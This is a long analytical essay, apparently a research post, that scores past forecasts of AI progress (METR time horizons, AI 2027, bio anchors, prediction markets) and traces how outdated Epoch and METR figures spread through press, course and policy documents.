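The survey asked for probabilities on OpenAI's risk levels, so the answers can be given a Brier score. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three and dropped the fourth category, persuasion. These answers score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to learn much about skill.

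Metaculus, a site where thousands of people publish forecasts, has scored its own AI forecasts. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the median of its users' forecasts scored 0.207, and a version that gives more weight to users with good track records scored 0.182. Critics had called the site's performance near chance. Metaculus replied with a simulation in which even a perfectly calibrated forecaster did worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, because the outcomes of many of these questions were highly uncertain.

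Its users forecast quantities better than yes-or-no outcomes. On 88 questions about quantities, their error was 44% lower than if they had treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely. On the yes-or-no questions, it was only 17% lower than if they had always answered 50%. In the 2025 survey, forecasts were likewise good for benchmark scores and poor for whether OpenAI would change a rating.

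An older set of forecasts comes from AI Impacts' 2016 survey of AI researchers. About six years later, Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked whether 32 specific tasks, such as writing a hit song, had become feasible. The researchers had expected about 9 of them to be feasible by then, and Levermore judged that 10 were. Their Brier score was 0.19. If they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or two-thirds as long, the score would have worsened to 0.26 or 0.27.

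So a score of about 0.2 is normal for AI questions, but not very impressive. Somebody who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would be feasible, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored 0.215. The experts were right about the overall pace but knew only a little about which tasks would become feasible first. Levermore found that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the experts expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

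### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

Cotra came third among the 421 people in the 2025 survey, despite overestimating most of the benchmark scores and predicting revenue of only $17 billion. In January 2026, Cotra published median forecasts for the end of 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. They included a time horizon of 24 hours (20th percentile 15 hours, 80th percentile 40 hours) and a record score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, up from 154.

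The two forecasts are based on trends from different periods. The index had recently been rising by 15.5 points a year, and adding that to 154 gives almost exactly the forecast of 169. For the time horizon, Cotra started from the slower pace since 2019 and added only a few hours. Using the recent pace would have produced a much higher forecast. On METR's first task set, horizons had doubled every 109 days since 2024, and at that pace they would grow from Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours and 49 minutes to about 60 hours by the end of 2026.

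In March, after METR estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra abandoned the January forecast as too low and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if METR could still measure it. Cotra also pointed to projects outside METR's tests that would have taken a person weeks or months, such as a C compiler that AI agents had written. Cotra kept the probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year at 10%. Other forecasters had said this was a bit high in January, but by March it felt about right to Cotra again.

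The January forecast has held up better than Cotra expected. Faisal reports that in November METR measured the best models at a time horizon of about a working week on its new tasks. If that means 40 hours, the median forecast of 24 hours was 0.7 doublings too low, and the outcome is at the top of the original range. An outcome that high or higher should occur one time in five. To reach the revised figure of 100 hours, METR would have to measure a model by the end of December with two and a half times the November horizon, or 1.3 doublings more. The comparison is loose because METR changed its tasks between the forecast and the November result, as Cotra had predicted it would have to.

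The record score on the index is close to the forecast target of 169. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported a record of 166.

### A market that moved the wrong way

On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, traders forecast the longest time horizon that METR would report for any model released by the end of August 2026. The market, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, showed how fast horizons would have to double from GPT-5's to reach each range traders could bet on.

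| Longest time horizon | Doubling time needed | September 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 6 hours | Over 9 months | 18% | 16% | 4% |
| 6 to 8 hours | 7 to 9 months | 12% | 28% | 8% |
| 8 to 12 hours | 5.3 to 7 months | 22% | 25% | 32% |
| 12 to 16 hours | 4.5 to 5.3 months | 17% | 17% | 36% |
| 16 to 24 hours | 3.7 to 4.5 months | 19% | 11% | 16% |
| 24 hours or more | Under 3.7 months | 11% | 4% | 5% |

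METR's May 2026 figure for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, which puts the outcome in one of the top two ranges but isn't precise enough to show which. The rules also allowed the market to end without a winner if METR changed its tasks too much. Traders had given the top two ranges a 30% chance in September, 15% in December and 21% in February, so the odds were furthest from the outcome in December.

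The market's forecast probably fell in the autumn because of a few slow months, in which METR's record had risen only from 2 hours 17 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes. The median trader went from expecting a doubling about every five and a half months to about every six and a half, close to METR's original headline figure. One wrong market proves little, since events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven. The market was also small, with 13 traders in September and 32 by February.

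METR's own staff did not forecast much better. In an informal poll quoted in the comments on the Manifold market, about a dozen METR employees gave a 68% chance of a horizon over 16 hours by the end of 2026, and a 29% chance of over 32 hours. The November result exceeds both thresholds. They were right that the horizon would be hard to measure, though, giving a 40% chance that the question would have no clear answer.

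Traders in a second market, Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, had similar expectations. In February they gave a 34% chance of a time horizon over 24 hours and a 14% chance of one over 40 hours. Cotra's January median was therefore higher than the market's, though it soon seemed too low.

### *AI 2027*, behind and then ahead

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how a fictional company automates its own research during 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the team, explains that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a median forecast of 2028 and that others on the team had later ones. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year. The post suggests reading the scenario as "80th percentile fast", which means an 80% chance that reality would be slower.

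| Date of verdict | Measure | Result compared with *AI 2027* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | About 75%, against a predicted 85% |
| Early 2026 | Average over categories | About 65% of the predicted pace |
| Early 2026 | 80% time horizon, curve as first published | 0.66x the predicted pace |
| Early 2026 | 80% time horizon, corrected curve | 1.04x the predicted pace |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI's yearly revenue | About $20 billion, against $18 billion |
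| November 2026 | Acceleration caused by AI | Five months ahead |

Readers raised the first doubts about the AI 2027 scenario's forecast. In August 2025, tdo (2025) posted METR's results for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*, including an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter called this strong evidence against the scenario's curve, which reached four hours by the end of the year. When the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), it explained that the curve on the published graph was wrong. METR's measurements put progress a third behind the scenario when compared with that curve, but slightly ahead when compared with a typical path from the model behind the scenario.

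The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. The project averaged within categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them are about compute, which was mostly on pace. The project reasonably preferred the category average, which gives its own scenario a lower grade, because it considers compute less informative about the pace of AI progress.

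Even the compute grade is debatable. The project's best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that no leading company had trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4.5. But Epoch lists Grok 4 at more than twice GPT-4.5's training compute.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025. In December its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old model had, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before then. In August 2026 the project moved its dates slightly earlier, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the team felt somewhat more confident in them.

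Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to put AI's effect on the pace of progress at 1.7x. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would exist before 2029. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In November, everyone in the group expected it in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed down.

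They checked the new date with several simple extrapolations. Extending the recent pace of AI progress gave July or September 2027, and extending what Anthropic's staff report about their own productivity gave mid-2028. Among the runs of their model that matched the 1.7x figure, the median was February 2027. The methods use different data, but METR's report was the largest single influence on the forecast. Assuming again that AI causes 80% of the speedup, METR's range of 1.3x to 3x for the total becomes 1.24x to 2.6x for AI's part. At the low end, the August model would have had to account for a much smaller speedup.

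*AI 2027* projected that AI would speed up software research 1.9x by the end of 2026. The 1.7x figure is for overall progress, part of which comes from growth in training compute, so it implies a larger speedup in software research. If compute grows 5x a year regardless, and better methods normally add another 3x, overall progress can be 1.7 times as fast only if methods improve about 2.7 times as fast as before. On that rough calculation, the software speedup is well above the scenario's 1.9x. The grade from early 2026 had put this speedup behind schedule, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025.

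### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" is a longer test of trend-based forecasting. It estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can, would arrive. Cotra estimated how much training compute AGI would need, using comparisons such as the computing power of the human brain, and then how quickly that much would become available. Better algorithms count as extra compute because they achieve the same result with fewer operations. The central date was in the 2050s. The report predates both Epoch and METR, but its inputs can be checked against Epoch's later data.

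Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who scored Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model. Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper, but they left out the growing length of training runs. They expected algorithmic efficiency to improve 1.3x a year, while Epoch estimates 3x. Altogether, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, against 10.7x in Epoch's data. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap.

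The model has to cross roughly twelve orders of magnitude, so the growth rate matters enormously:

12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years, but 12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

Counting from 2020, that is the difference between about 2042 and about 2032. Davidson's version had a median of 2043, and Crox got 2030 with Epoch's numbers.

The algorithm estimate came mainly from a paper by Hernandez and Brown, who had retrained six image classifiers. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, which is a 1.7x gain in efficiency each year. Cotra reasoned that researchers could improve faster on such a narrow, well-defined test than on AGI, and lowered the rate to 1.3x. Later research suggested that progress was instead faster on frontier models, because their methods had much more room to improve, while researchers had already found the simplest improvements for an easy task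 like matching AlexNet. The 1.7x figure accounted for about 70% of the error on algorithms, and Cotra's adjustment added the rest. Cotra had said that the algorithm estimate was the least researched part of the model.

Astral Codex Ten treats the history as encouraging because correcting one or two inputs gives a date that many people now find plausible, though that reflects current opinion rather than an observed outcome. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the hard part was always estimating how much compute AGI needs, and that Cotra got this badly wrong too. Nobody can check that estimate against an outcome yet. It is easier to show that the model was overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast, partly because it used single values instead of ranges for important inputs, including the rate of algorithmic progress.

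### Whose errors, and in which direction

Epoch's 2022 projection of when text would run out was too early because Epoch underestimated how much usable text existed. Most of the later errors came from using a sound measurement for a purpose it didn't fit. METR's seven-month doubling time described 2019 to early 2025 well, as the improvement rate in Hernandez and Brown's paper did for image classifiers. Forecasters then had to decide whether those rates applied to the next year or to a different kind of AI. The people who drew the mistaken *AI 2027* curve are entirely responsible for it, while the organizers of the 2025 survey share the blame for the low revenue forecasts. METR's employees knew the time horizon data better than anyone and still underestimated 2026, so knowing the trend well didn't help them much in guessing whether it would change.

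Forecasts of AI capabilities for 2025 erred in both directions. Forecasters underestimated scores on Cybench and OSWorld and overestimated them on SWE-bench Verified, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than occurred. GPT-5's time horizon was 1.8 doublings below the eight hours that ryan_greenblatt had thought possible by August 2025. For 2026, nearly every error on time horizons and on AI's contribution to research was an underestimate.

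A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that the forecasts may have been low because outside social pressure had fixed the answer in advance. On this view, a better estimate of algorithmic progress would only have led Cotra to adjust some other input until the date sounded reasonable again. The downward adjustment to 1.3x fits this idea, but Cotra gave specific reasons for it and invited readers to choose their own values.

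Overreaction to the latest result fits more of the record. The median FrontierMath forecast went from too low to too high when o3 appeared. Manifold traders cut the odds of a long time horizon after a slow autumn, shortly before progress picked up. Cotra's revision after Claude Opus 4.6 may also have gone too far. The AI Futures Project pushed its dates back during 2025, then brought them forward sharply after a single report. Some of these changes may yet prove right, but a forecast made just after a surprising model probably leans too far in the direction of the surprise.

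The series of underestimates in 2026 is weaker evidence of a general bias than it seems, because Cotra, the Manifold traders and METR's staff all forecast the same number and made nearly the same mistake. Also, when forecasts are checked early, those that were too low can be identified sooner than those that were too high.

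## Whether the extrapolated number measures what readers take it to measure

The forecasters who underestimated 2026 were predicting a number that METR would report. Most readers want to know something else, such as how much of a researcher's job AI can take over. Even a projection that gets METR's number exactly right can mislead them, because doing well on METR's test tasks isn't the same as doing well at work.

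For a time horizon, the gap between the measure and its meaning is a ratio:

gap = horizon on test tasks ÷ horizon on real work

If the gap stays constant, both horizons grow at the same rate, and the real-work horizon trails by log₂(gap) doublings. Kwa and colleagues relied on this reasoning when they wrote that AI would handle many software tasks of days or weeks within a decade, even if their measurements were off by a factor of 10. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, which takes almost two years at seven months per doubling and one year at 3.6 months. But if the gap grows, the chart also overstates how fast AI is improving at real work.

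### METR's own list of misreadings

In a list of limitations that METR published in January 2026, Thomas Kwa first warns against mistaking the time horizon for how long an AI can work alone. Kwa also warns against reading the number too precisely, and sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that people can hand over every task shorter than two hours. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because reliability is critical and errors are hard to spot. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation either. Even if the AI needs help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described AI as "getting twice as good" every seven months, the reading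 Kwa warns against.

Horizons also differ between kinds of work. They are similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at its screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours for software but about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Even within software, METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, since someone who already knew the project would need less time.

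METR's tests probably overestimate how well models do real work. A computer must be able to grade the answers, and AI companies can use any task of that kind for reinforcement learning. To avoid the overestimate, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do, which Kwa says is hard. Very long horizons are also ambiguous, because METR had no tasks in which a model talks with a person as it works. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who gets none.

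Many readers want to convert the horizon into an estimate of how much faster research goes. That would require records of how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing the rest of the work themselves. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that measures the speed-up directly. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. This result is closer to what those readers want than any horizon is, although the pilot covers one task with an easily measured result and compares two models rather than AI with no AI.

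### Why 50% and 80% give such different lengths

Task length predicts a model's success only loosely, so the success curve falls slowly, and a modest increase in the required success rate cuts the length a lot. Rearranging METR's curve gives the task length at which a model succeeds with probability p:

length = h × ((1 − p) ÷ p)^(1 ÷ β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. For GPT-5, tdo quotes METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a β of about 0.81. The same curve then gives the other lengths:

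| Required success rate | Task length for GPT-5 |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 98% | 70 seconds |
| 99% | 30 seconds |

The bottom rows are only calculations. Kwa thinks estimating a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of lengths. A model with a true success rate of 99% would pass 300 tasks in a row only about one time in twenty, so with a smaller set it would be hard to distinguish from a model at 98%. The tasks would also need to be almost free of faults, because if 2% were broken, no model could score above 98% and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

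The 80% horizon is calculated from the same curve as the 50% horizon, not measured separately, so a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

### Naam's argument

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons like these with data on work inside AI companies. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. METR's chart shows performance on benchmarks, which favor clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark.
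2. Forecasters extend the chart, or convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into time horizons, and treat the result as what AI can do in real research.
3. OpenAI and Google have now published data on how AI performs in their employees' own work.
4. At 80% success, the horizons implied by the models' ECI scores are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.
5. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.
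6. The charts are therefore wrong about both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

Naam also estimates that the best model on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Two months before the twelve-minute figure, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The two are hard to reconcile, but OpenAI's definition of an intern sets no required success rate and covers only well-defined tasks under human direction.

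Naam's OpenAI data come from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI's November follow-up to an earlier publication with the same main title. It covers how researchers use coding agents, how they divide their time, and how much code and how many experiments they produce. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives some of the success rates. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 23% without human help in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

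These rates allow a rough check of Naam's fifth premise. Placing each band at its geometric midpoint and drawing METR's curve through the two points gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row is a loose estimate because it lies well outside the two bands, though 16 minutes is fairly close to the 12 that Naam's ratios imply. Over the same seven months, a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would have grown 3.8x. By this estimate, the gap roughly tripled at 80% success but widened by only about half at 50%. Naam is probably right that real work is improving more slowly than the benchmark. But the size of the difference depends heavily on the success rate, and Naam's headline comparison uses the rate that makes it look larger.

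The evidence from Google is more limited. Naam takes Google's numbers from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) broadly agrees with Naam. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and says people remain involved even where AI has automated parts of the work.

### Objections to the comparison

Naam responds to three objections, the first being that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. The index isn't measured in hours, so anyone who converts it to hours has to assume a relationship between the two.

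The objection seems to undermine Naam's largest ratios. In November METR estimated the best models' 50% time horizon at about a working week. Since 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter, that suggests an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours, far below Naam's 26.7. But the objection doesn't undermine the smaller ratios. Seven to 10 hours is about 33 to 50 times as long as 12 minutes, and that comparison doesn't use the ECI.

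Even if Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, that can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare each company's models on benchmarks with the same company's models at work. Anthropic would need a lead of five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current pace, for its real-work horizon to be 33 times OpenAI's. Nothing public points to a lead that long, although Anthropic had METR redact most of the evidence that would help settle the question. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

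The objection about impossible tasks is better. Employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. If a fifth of their requests are like this, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time. If 15% are, leaving them out raises the October horizon in the rough fit from 16 minutes to 33, which would halve the gap. A comparison with humans would help, because it isn't clear how often an OpenAI researcher would finish a colleague's four-hour task without asking any questions. Only about half of the experts' attempts on METR's longer tasks in 2025 succeeded.

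Two other differences between the datasets may matter as much. The OpenAI rates count only tasks that an agent finishes without human intervention. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months needed at least one intervention. Asking one sensible question halfway through a vague assignment is not the same kind of failure as giving a wrong answer on a METR task. The datasets may also measure hours differently, with METR using the time a newcomer to the code needs and OpenAI the time a researcher who knows it needs. If the newcomer takes five times as long, 12 minutes of the researcher's time is an hour on METR's scale, and a 33-fold gap shrinks to about 7-fold.

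Naam has good evidence that a company can't hand an agent several hours of unsupervised work just because its benchmark horizon is several hours. The claim about future growth is weaker, because it rests on about four months of data from one company. Researchers also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which can hold down the success rate within each band. If the gap stopped widening at a factor of 33 and the doubling time were 3.6 months, real work would reach any given horizon about a year and a half after the benchmark did. That delay matters much more to a company planning for 2027 than to a government planning for 2035.

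### Tasks that need judgment

METR has begun to test some of what its original tasks left out. In the title of their November update, Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, which summarized a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored them and considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments, called LMCA, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September (METR, 2026).

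Models have improved on these tasks. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The bar must be fairly low if a model can pass it without producing anything METR would use. Two verbal grades are also not enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

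Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist outside METR who has been following these evaluations, welcomed the move to more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. Kapoor thought a fuller understanding would take much more research.

A model can be strong on one kind of task and weak on another. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

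Reinforcement learning is a likely reason for the difference, since it works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up in 2024, but likewise warns that the measures that accelerated were mostly about programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have accelerated elsewhere. The main open question is whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to choosing a research direction, and a longer time horizon on checkable tasks can't settle it.

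### Running out of text, and growth in compute

Epoch projected when developers would run out of human-written text to train on, but many readers took the date as the year AI progress would stall. Running out of text would stall progress only if developers had no other way to improve their models, and they have several, including the reinforcement learning behind much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Even a perfectly accurate projection would therefore not help much in predicting when progress will slow.

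Training compute is an input too, and its growth rate is a poor guide to how fast capabilities grow. By Epoch's estimates, compute grew about as fast after April 2024 as before, while record ECI scores rose almost twice as fast. If compute grew 4.5x a year throughout, each tenfold increase came with about 13 more points before April 2024 and about 24 after. A forecaster who projected compute perfectly but assumed the earlier ratio of points to compute growth would have missed almost half of the later gains.

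## How outdated figures keep circulating in the press and in policy

Readers who know exactly what a headline figure measures may still be looking at an outdated or garbled version of it. When later writers get Epoch's and METR's figures wrong, they usually cite a figure the publisher has since replaced, give a figure the wrong date, leave out the condition attached to it, or misread it from the start.

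METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours. Within eleven days, in March 2026, it corrected the estimate to about 12 hours. Two months later, a forecast by akimakimov in *AGI Progress Journal* that started from 14.5 hours was still online.

An article by Dudov that was on the website Aigazine in April 2026 describes Epoch's text projection as research that Epoch "just dropped", but the projection came out in June 2024. The article may be almost as old as the projection, in which case the description was accurate when published and became outdated while the article stayed online.

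Epoch projected that developers would use up the stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032 if current trends continued. *AI training data runs out 2026*, which was online in June 2026, drops that condition. It says the text "will run out" in those years and calls this "not speculation".

The Washington Times (2024) misread a growth rate from an Epoch study within days of the study's publication. In the study, text datasets were growing about 2.5x a year and computing power about 4x a year. The newspaper wrote that computing power was growing at "four times that rate", which would be 10x a year. Over three years, that error turns a 64-fold increase in computing power into a 1,000-fold increase.

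In the same article, Dudov also wrote that text would run out by 2028 "with 80% confidence". Epoch's 80% interval runs from 2026 to 2032, and 2028 is the median, so the chance of text running out by then is closer to even.

### The AI Index and text running out "this year"

In April 2024, Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, reported in its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* that computer scientists could use up the stock of high-quality text "by 2024". The date came from Epoch's 2022 study. Stanford HAI correctly reprinted all of Epoch's medians and 90% intervals, but it labeled them "Epoch, 2023" and left out the warning about unrealistic assumptions and the forecast of a 20% chance of a slowdown, both of which Villalobos and colleagues had published on the same web page.

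One of the dates in Epoch's table had already passed when the AI Index came out, which is easy to miss because the table gives dates as decimals. The compute-based median for high-quality text was 2024.1, or early February 2024, two months before the release. The other median, 2024.5, was less than three months after it. If the AI Index had printed calendar dates, someone might have asked whether the text had run out.

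"By 2024" also sounds more urgent than "likely before 2026", the phrase in the abstract of the 2022 paper by Villalobos and colleagues. Both phrases fit the same table, because the AI Index used the medians, while the abstract's date is near the top of the 90% intervals.

The press then shortened the claim further. Quach describes headlines that week about the largest models running out of new text to scrape by the end of the year. The press had dropped the qualifier "high-quality", although Epoch had expected lower-quality text to last until at least 2030. It had also called Epoch's calculation "a Stanford study", so a reader who wanted to check for an update would have looked in the wrong place.

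The AI Index cited the figure two months before Epoch published a replacement, so the figure had not technically been superseded. But it was 17 months old, and Epoch's director was already telling reporters that the estimate had changed. Epoch was one of the AI Index's data providers, so asking it whether the date still held would probably have revealed the change.

### "As early as 2026"

Epoch published the replacement on 6 June 2024. O'Brien (2024) reported the full range of 2026 to 2032 the same day in an Associated Press story, *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out*. He also mentioned that Epoch had previously forecast an earlier cutoff for high-quality text.

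Other outlets introduced O'Brien's story with different dates, or with none. In its headline, PBS wrote that text could run out "as early as 2026". The Star's *AI ‘gold rush’ for chatbot training data could run out* (2024) has no date in its headline. MoneySense's *Will the AI “gold rush” last?* introduced the story with "by the end of the decade". The reporting was the same, so a reader's impression of the date depended on which site they visited.

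Live Science's *AI models could devour all of the internet's written knowledge by 2026* dropped "as early as" from its headline. If the 20% of probability outside Epoch's interval is split evenly between the two ends, text had only about a one in ten chance of running out before the interval began. Neither O'Brien's story nor the Live Science article gave the median of 2028, which would have been the most useful single date.

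The early end of the range came from Epoch itself, whose summary warned that text could run out "even earlier if intensely overtrained". A company that depends on web text might reasonably plan for that. But a headline that gives only 2026 hides the revision. Epoch's 2022 abstract projected that text would run out before 2026. Two years later, Epoch pushed its central date back by four years, but someone who only skimmed the headlines would have seen 2026 both times.

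### One arXiv number for two results

The Live Science article also gave dates from the 2022 paper for low-quality text (2030 to 2050) and images (2030 to 2060). The 2024 study gave no separate dates for either, so Live Science mixed old and new projections in an article about a "new study".

This mistake is easy to make because both results have the same address. arXiv, the online archive where Epoch posted the paper, gives each paper a permanent number and stores later versions under it. Epoch uploaded the 2024 study as a new version of the 2022 paper, despite its new title, method and result. Villalobos and colleagues link to that number on Epoch's page about the 2024 study. arXiv numbers begin with the year and month of the first version, so the 2024 study's number still points to November 2022.

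Anyone who takes the year from the paper's arXiv number will cite the 2024 result as 2022. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation* probably made this mistake. It cites the 2022 paper, but its prediction that text will run out "within a few years" fits the 2024 version much better.

Reference lists show the confusion too. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) has three entries for Epoch's work on the question. Two are the same 2024 conference paper, listed under slightly different titles with identical page numbers. The third is a 2022 blog post, but the entry lists its authors in the 2024 paper's order, so whoever compiled the list seems to have combined the two.

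Websites that copy papers from arXiv also spread outdated figures if they don't update their copies. In March 2026, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and discuss papers, still showed the 2022 title and abstract of a paper by Villalobos and colleagues. An AI-generated summary above the abstract included a forecast that high-quality text would run out "by 2026". That date had already passed, and nothing on the page showed that the researchers had replaced the forecast almost two years earlier.

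Storing both versions under one arXiv number helps people who follow an old link, because they land on the newest result. But the citation "Villalobos et al., 2022" can now refer to 10 trillion tokens or 300 trillion, and to 2024 or 2028. Citing the version number would fix this, as would a notice on the older pages. Epoch's own 2022 web page had no such notice in September 2026. The AI Index links to that page, so readers who follow the link still find the old dates, with no pointer to the new ones.

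### "Every seven months" after January 2026

METR's seven-month doubling time is harder to call outdated. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published on 29 January 2026, shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 to 131 days but left the estimate since 2019 at about seven months. A writer in February could therefore correctly say that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, but not that they were still doubling at that pace, because METR's estimate for recent models was faster.

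Many people seem to have missed the change. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that news about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had overshadowed the new version, which the poster had only just found out about. Even journalists who spoke to METR used the old rate. On 25 February, Coast FM carried a Sky News report that gave the rate as "roughly every seven months" and then added that the latest results showed the trend speeding up. The report quotes Joel Becker of METR, who was "increasingly nervous" about the measurements, and explains the uncertainty well, but readers are likely to remember the seven-month figure.

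The old rate also appears in teaching material. *AI Doubling Rate*, a page on a course website, starts from a five-hour horizon in November 2025 and doubles it every seven months, reaching 10 hours in June 2026 and 40 hours in August 2027. Another course website has a copy of the page with an identical table, so the two sites count as only one piece of evidence. METR measured about 12 hours in February 2026, four months before the table reaches 10 hours, and about a working week in November 2026 (though on new tasks), nine months before it reaches 40. Both pages include the condition "if the 7-month doubling rate continues", but the rate needs updating.

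How much harm an old number does depends on what somebody builds on it. Starting from 14.5 hours, akimakimov forecast that AI would reach a 60-hour horizon, a milestone taken from *AI 2027*, in July 2026. The forecast used a doubling time of about 77 days:

log₂(60 ÷ 14.5) × 77 ≈ 158 days

log₂(60 ÷ 12) × 77 ≈ 179 days

The correction thus delays the milestone by only three weeks. The 77-day doubling time mattered far more, and it depended heavily on a few recent models. akimakimov also calculated a doubling time of 49 days from just two of them, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and suggested that Anthropic had made a breakthrough. Using 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and leaving GPT-5.2 unchanged would make that doubling time about 65 days. The correction probably lowered GPT-5.2's horizon as well, which would put the doubling time between 49 and 65 days.

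By contrast, Cotra used the corrected figure of 12 hours in March. Anyone who went back to METR could easily find it. Before TH2 came out, METR labeled its two sets of results "Time Horizon 1.1 (Current)" and "Time Horizon 1.0 (Mar 2025)". These labels were clearer than anything on Epoch's 2022 page, but they couldn't correct figures already copied elsewhere.

### Figures in government and international reports

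Old figures also appear in documents written for governments. The most prominent is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for policymakers published on 3 February 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute makes its own measurements, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months.

| Document | Figure | Vintage | Newer figure when it came out? |
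| --- | --- | --- | --- |
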